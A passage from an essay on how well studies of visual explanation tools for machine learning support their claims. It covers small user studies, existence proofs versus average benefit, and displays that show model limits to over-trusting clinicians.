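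A search for the worst results will also pick up tasks on which a model was merely unlucky. With 15 questions per task, a model whose true success rate is 60% will score below 40% on about one task in 30. Over thousands of tasks, this would produce a long list of false weaknesses.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that the weaknesses they found were real. They collected the tasks that various public models did worst on and gave them to GPT-4o, which hadn't been used to select them. GPT-4o also did significantly worse on these than on random tasks, so many of them must have been inherently harder. This doesn't confirm any one model's weaknesses, so an analyst should check those with new questions.

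The interface also includes a map of similar tasks and a page of surprising results. The evaluation covers the questions and the search methods, so it doesn't show whether analysts ask useful questions or choose better models as a result.

### How far a few experts' experience generalises

*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) reviewed 52 systems, including the What-If Tool, to see how well research on visual tools for machine learning supports its claims. The tools do many things besides plotting response functions, but 13 used PDPs or other plots of features.

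| Evidence | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| A case study or worked example | 52 |
| Users' opinions | 34 |
| The effect of a change on the model or its training | 19 |
| Users' measured performance | 8 |

Many of the examples came from the researchers rather than from outside users. Only 15 papers described an expert acting on something they learned from the tool, such as by correcting the training data.

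Subramonyam and Hullman distinguish an existence proof, which shows that a tool has helped at least once, from evidence that it helps on average. Evidence of an average benefit requires more cases and a comparison with what experts would do without the tool. The flat curve that exposed a bug is an existence proof. To estimate this benefit, researchers could give several teams models with hidden bugs and let only half the teams use the tool.

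In some papers, the same experts helped design a tool and then judged it, and many papers used data sets whose patterns researchers already knew. Few papers explained how the examples were chosen or how many were tried first. Subramonyam and Hullman recommend reporting this, along with how long people needed to learn the tool and where they got confused.

Small evaluations have continued since the review. Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five people, and *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) reports a test with two. Studies this small are useful for finding confusing parts of an interface, but they can't show how much a tool helps a typical analyst.

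### Displays for people who won't explore

Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthy skepticism in AI* that researchers have designed most visual explanations for the wrong user. These explanations aim to increase trust and assume that people want to explore the model. The people who build a model often do, but many later users already trust it too much and don't want to investigate it. Marai's team saw this with a system that predicts the results of cancer treatment. The people who helped build the system liked its display of similar patients, but wider audiences neither used the display nor saw its value. Some clinicians trusted predictions that the team knew were wrong.

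Marai and colleagues propose displays that show a model's limits without requiring interaction. These include galleries of its failures, compact charts of how its performance changes over time, and decision surfaces that reveal its reliance on misleading patterns. In one existing design, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon shows how much data supports a treatment recommendation. A second prediction, based on similar patients, appears beside the model's own to make the clinician pause.

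The evidence for the problem comes largely from the researchers' own experience, and they present the proposals as research questions. Decision surfaces need particular care because people in controlled experiments have read too much into them.

### What observation adds to the experiments

Participants in experiments are usually asked to read a value from a plot or predict an output. The analysts in these studies had other questions, such as whether a model was using a feature, why two versions differed and whether a model was ready for customers. Fred Hohman, who led a study of how data scientists read additive models, said that they tailor explanations to specific audiences (Georgia Tech, 2019). *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) found that interpretability work often aims to build trust between people in an organisation, as well as trust in the model. A plot can help build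 trust without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

Observation also shows that people more readily catch errors that contradict their expectations. The flat curve and the jump at age 38 were both visible in a plot of one feature. The researcher who saw the flat curve had expected the feature to matter. Most of the data scientists who saw the jump had no particular expectation about 38-year-olds, so they could easily invent a reason for it or ignore it.

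This suggests asking analysts to sketch the curve they expect before they see the real one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly found that people corrected a model's mistakes about apartment prices better if they had made their own estimates first. None of these studies tried this with curves. Sketching first would probably help most with faults that produce an odd shape, such as the jump at 38, and wouldn't help with faults that produce the curve everyone expects.
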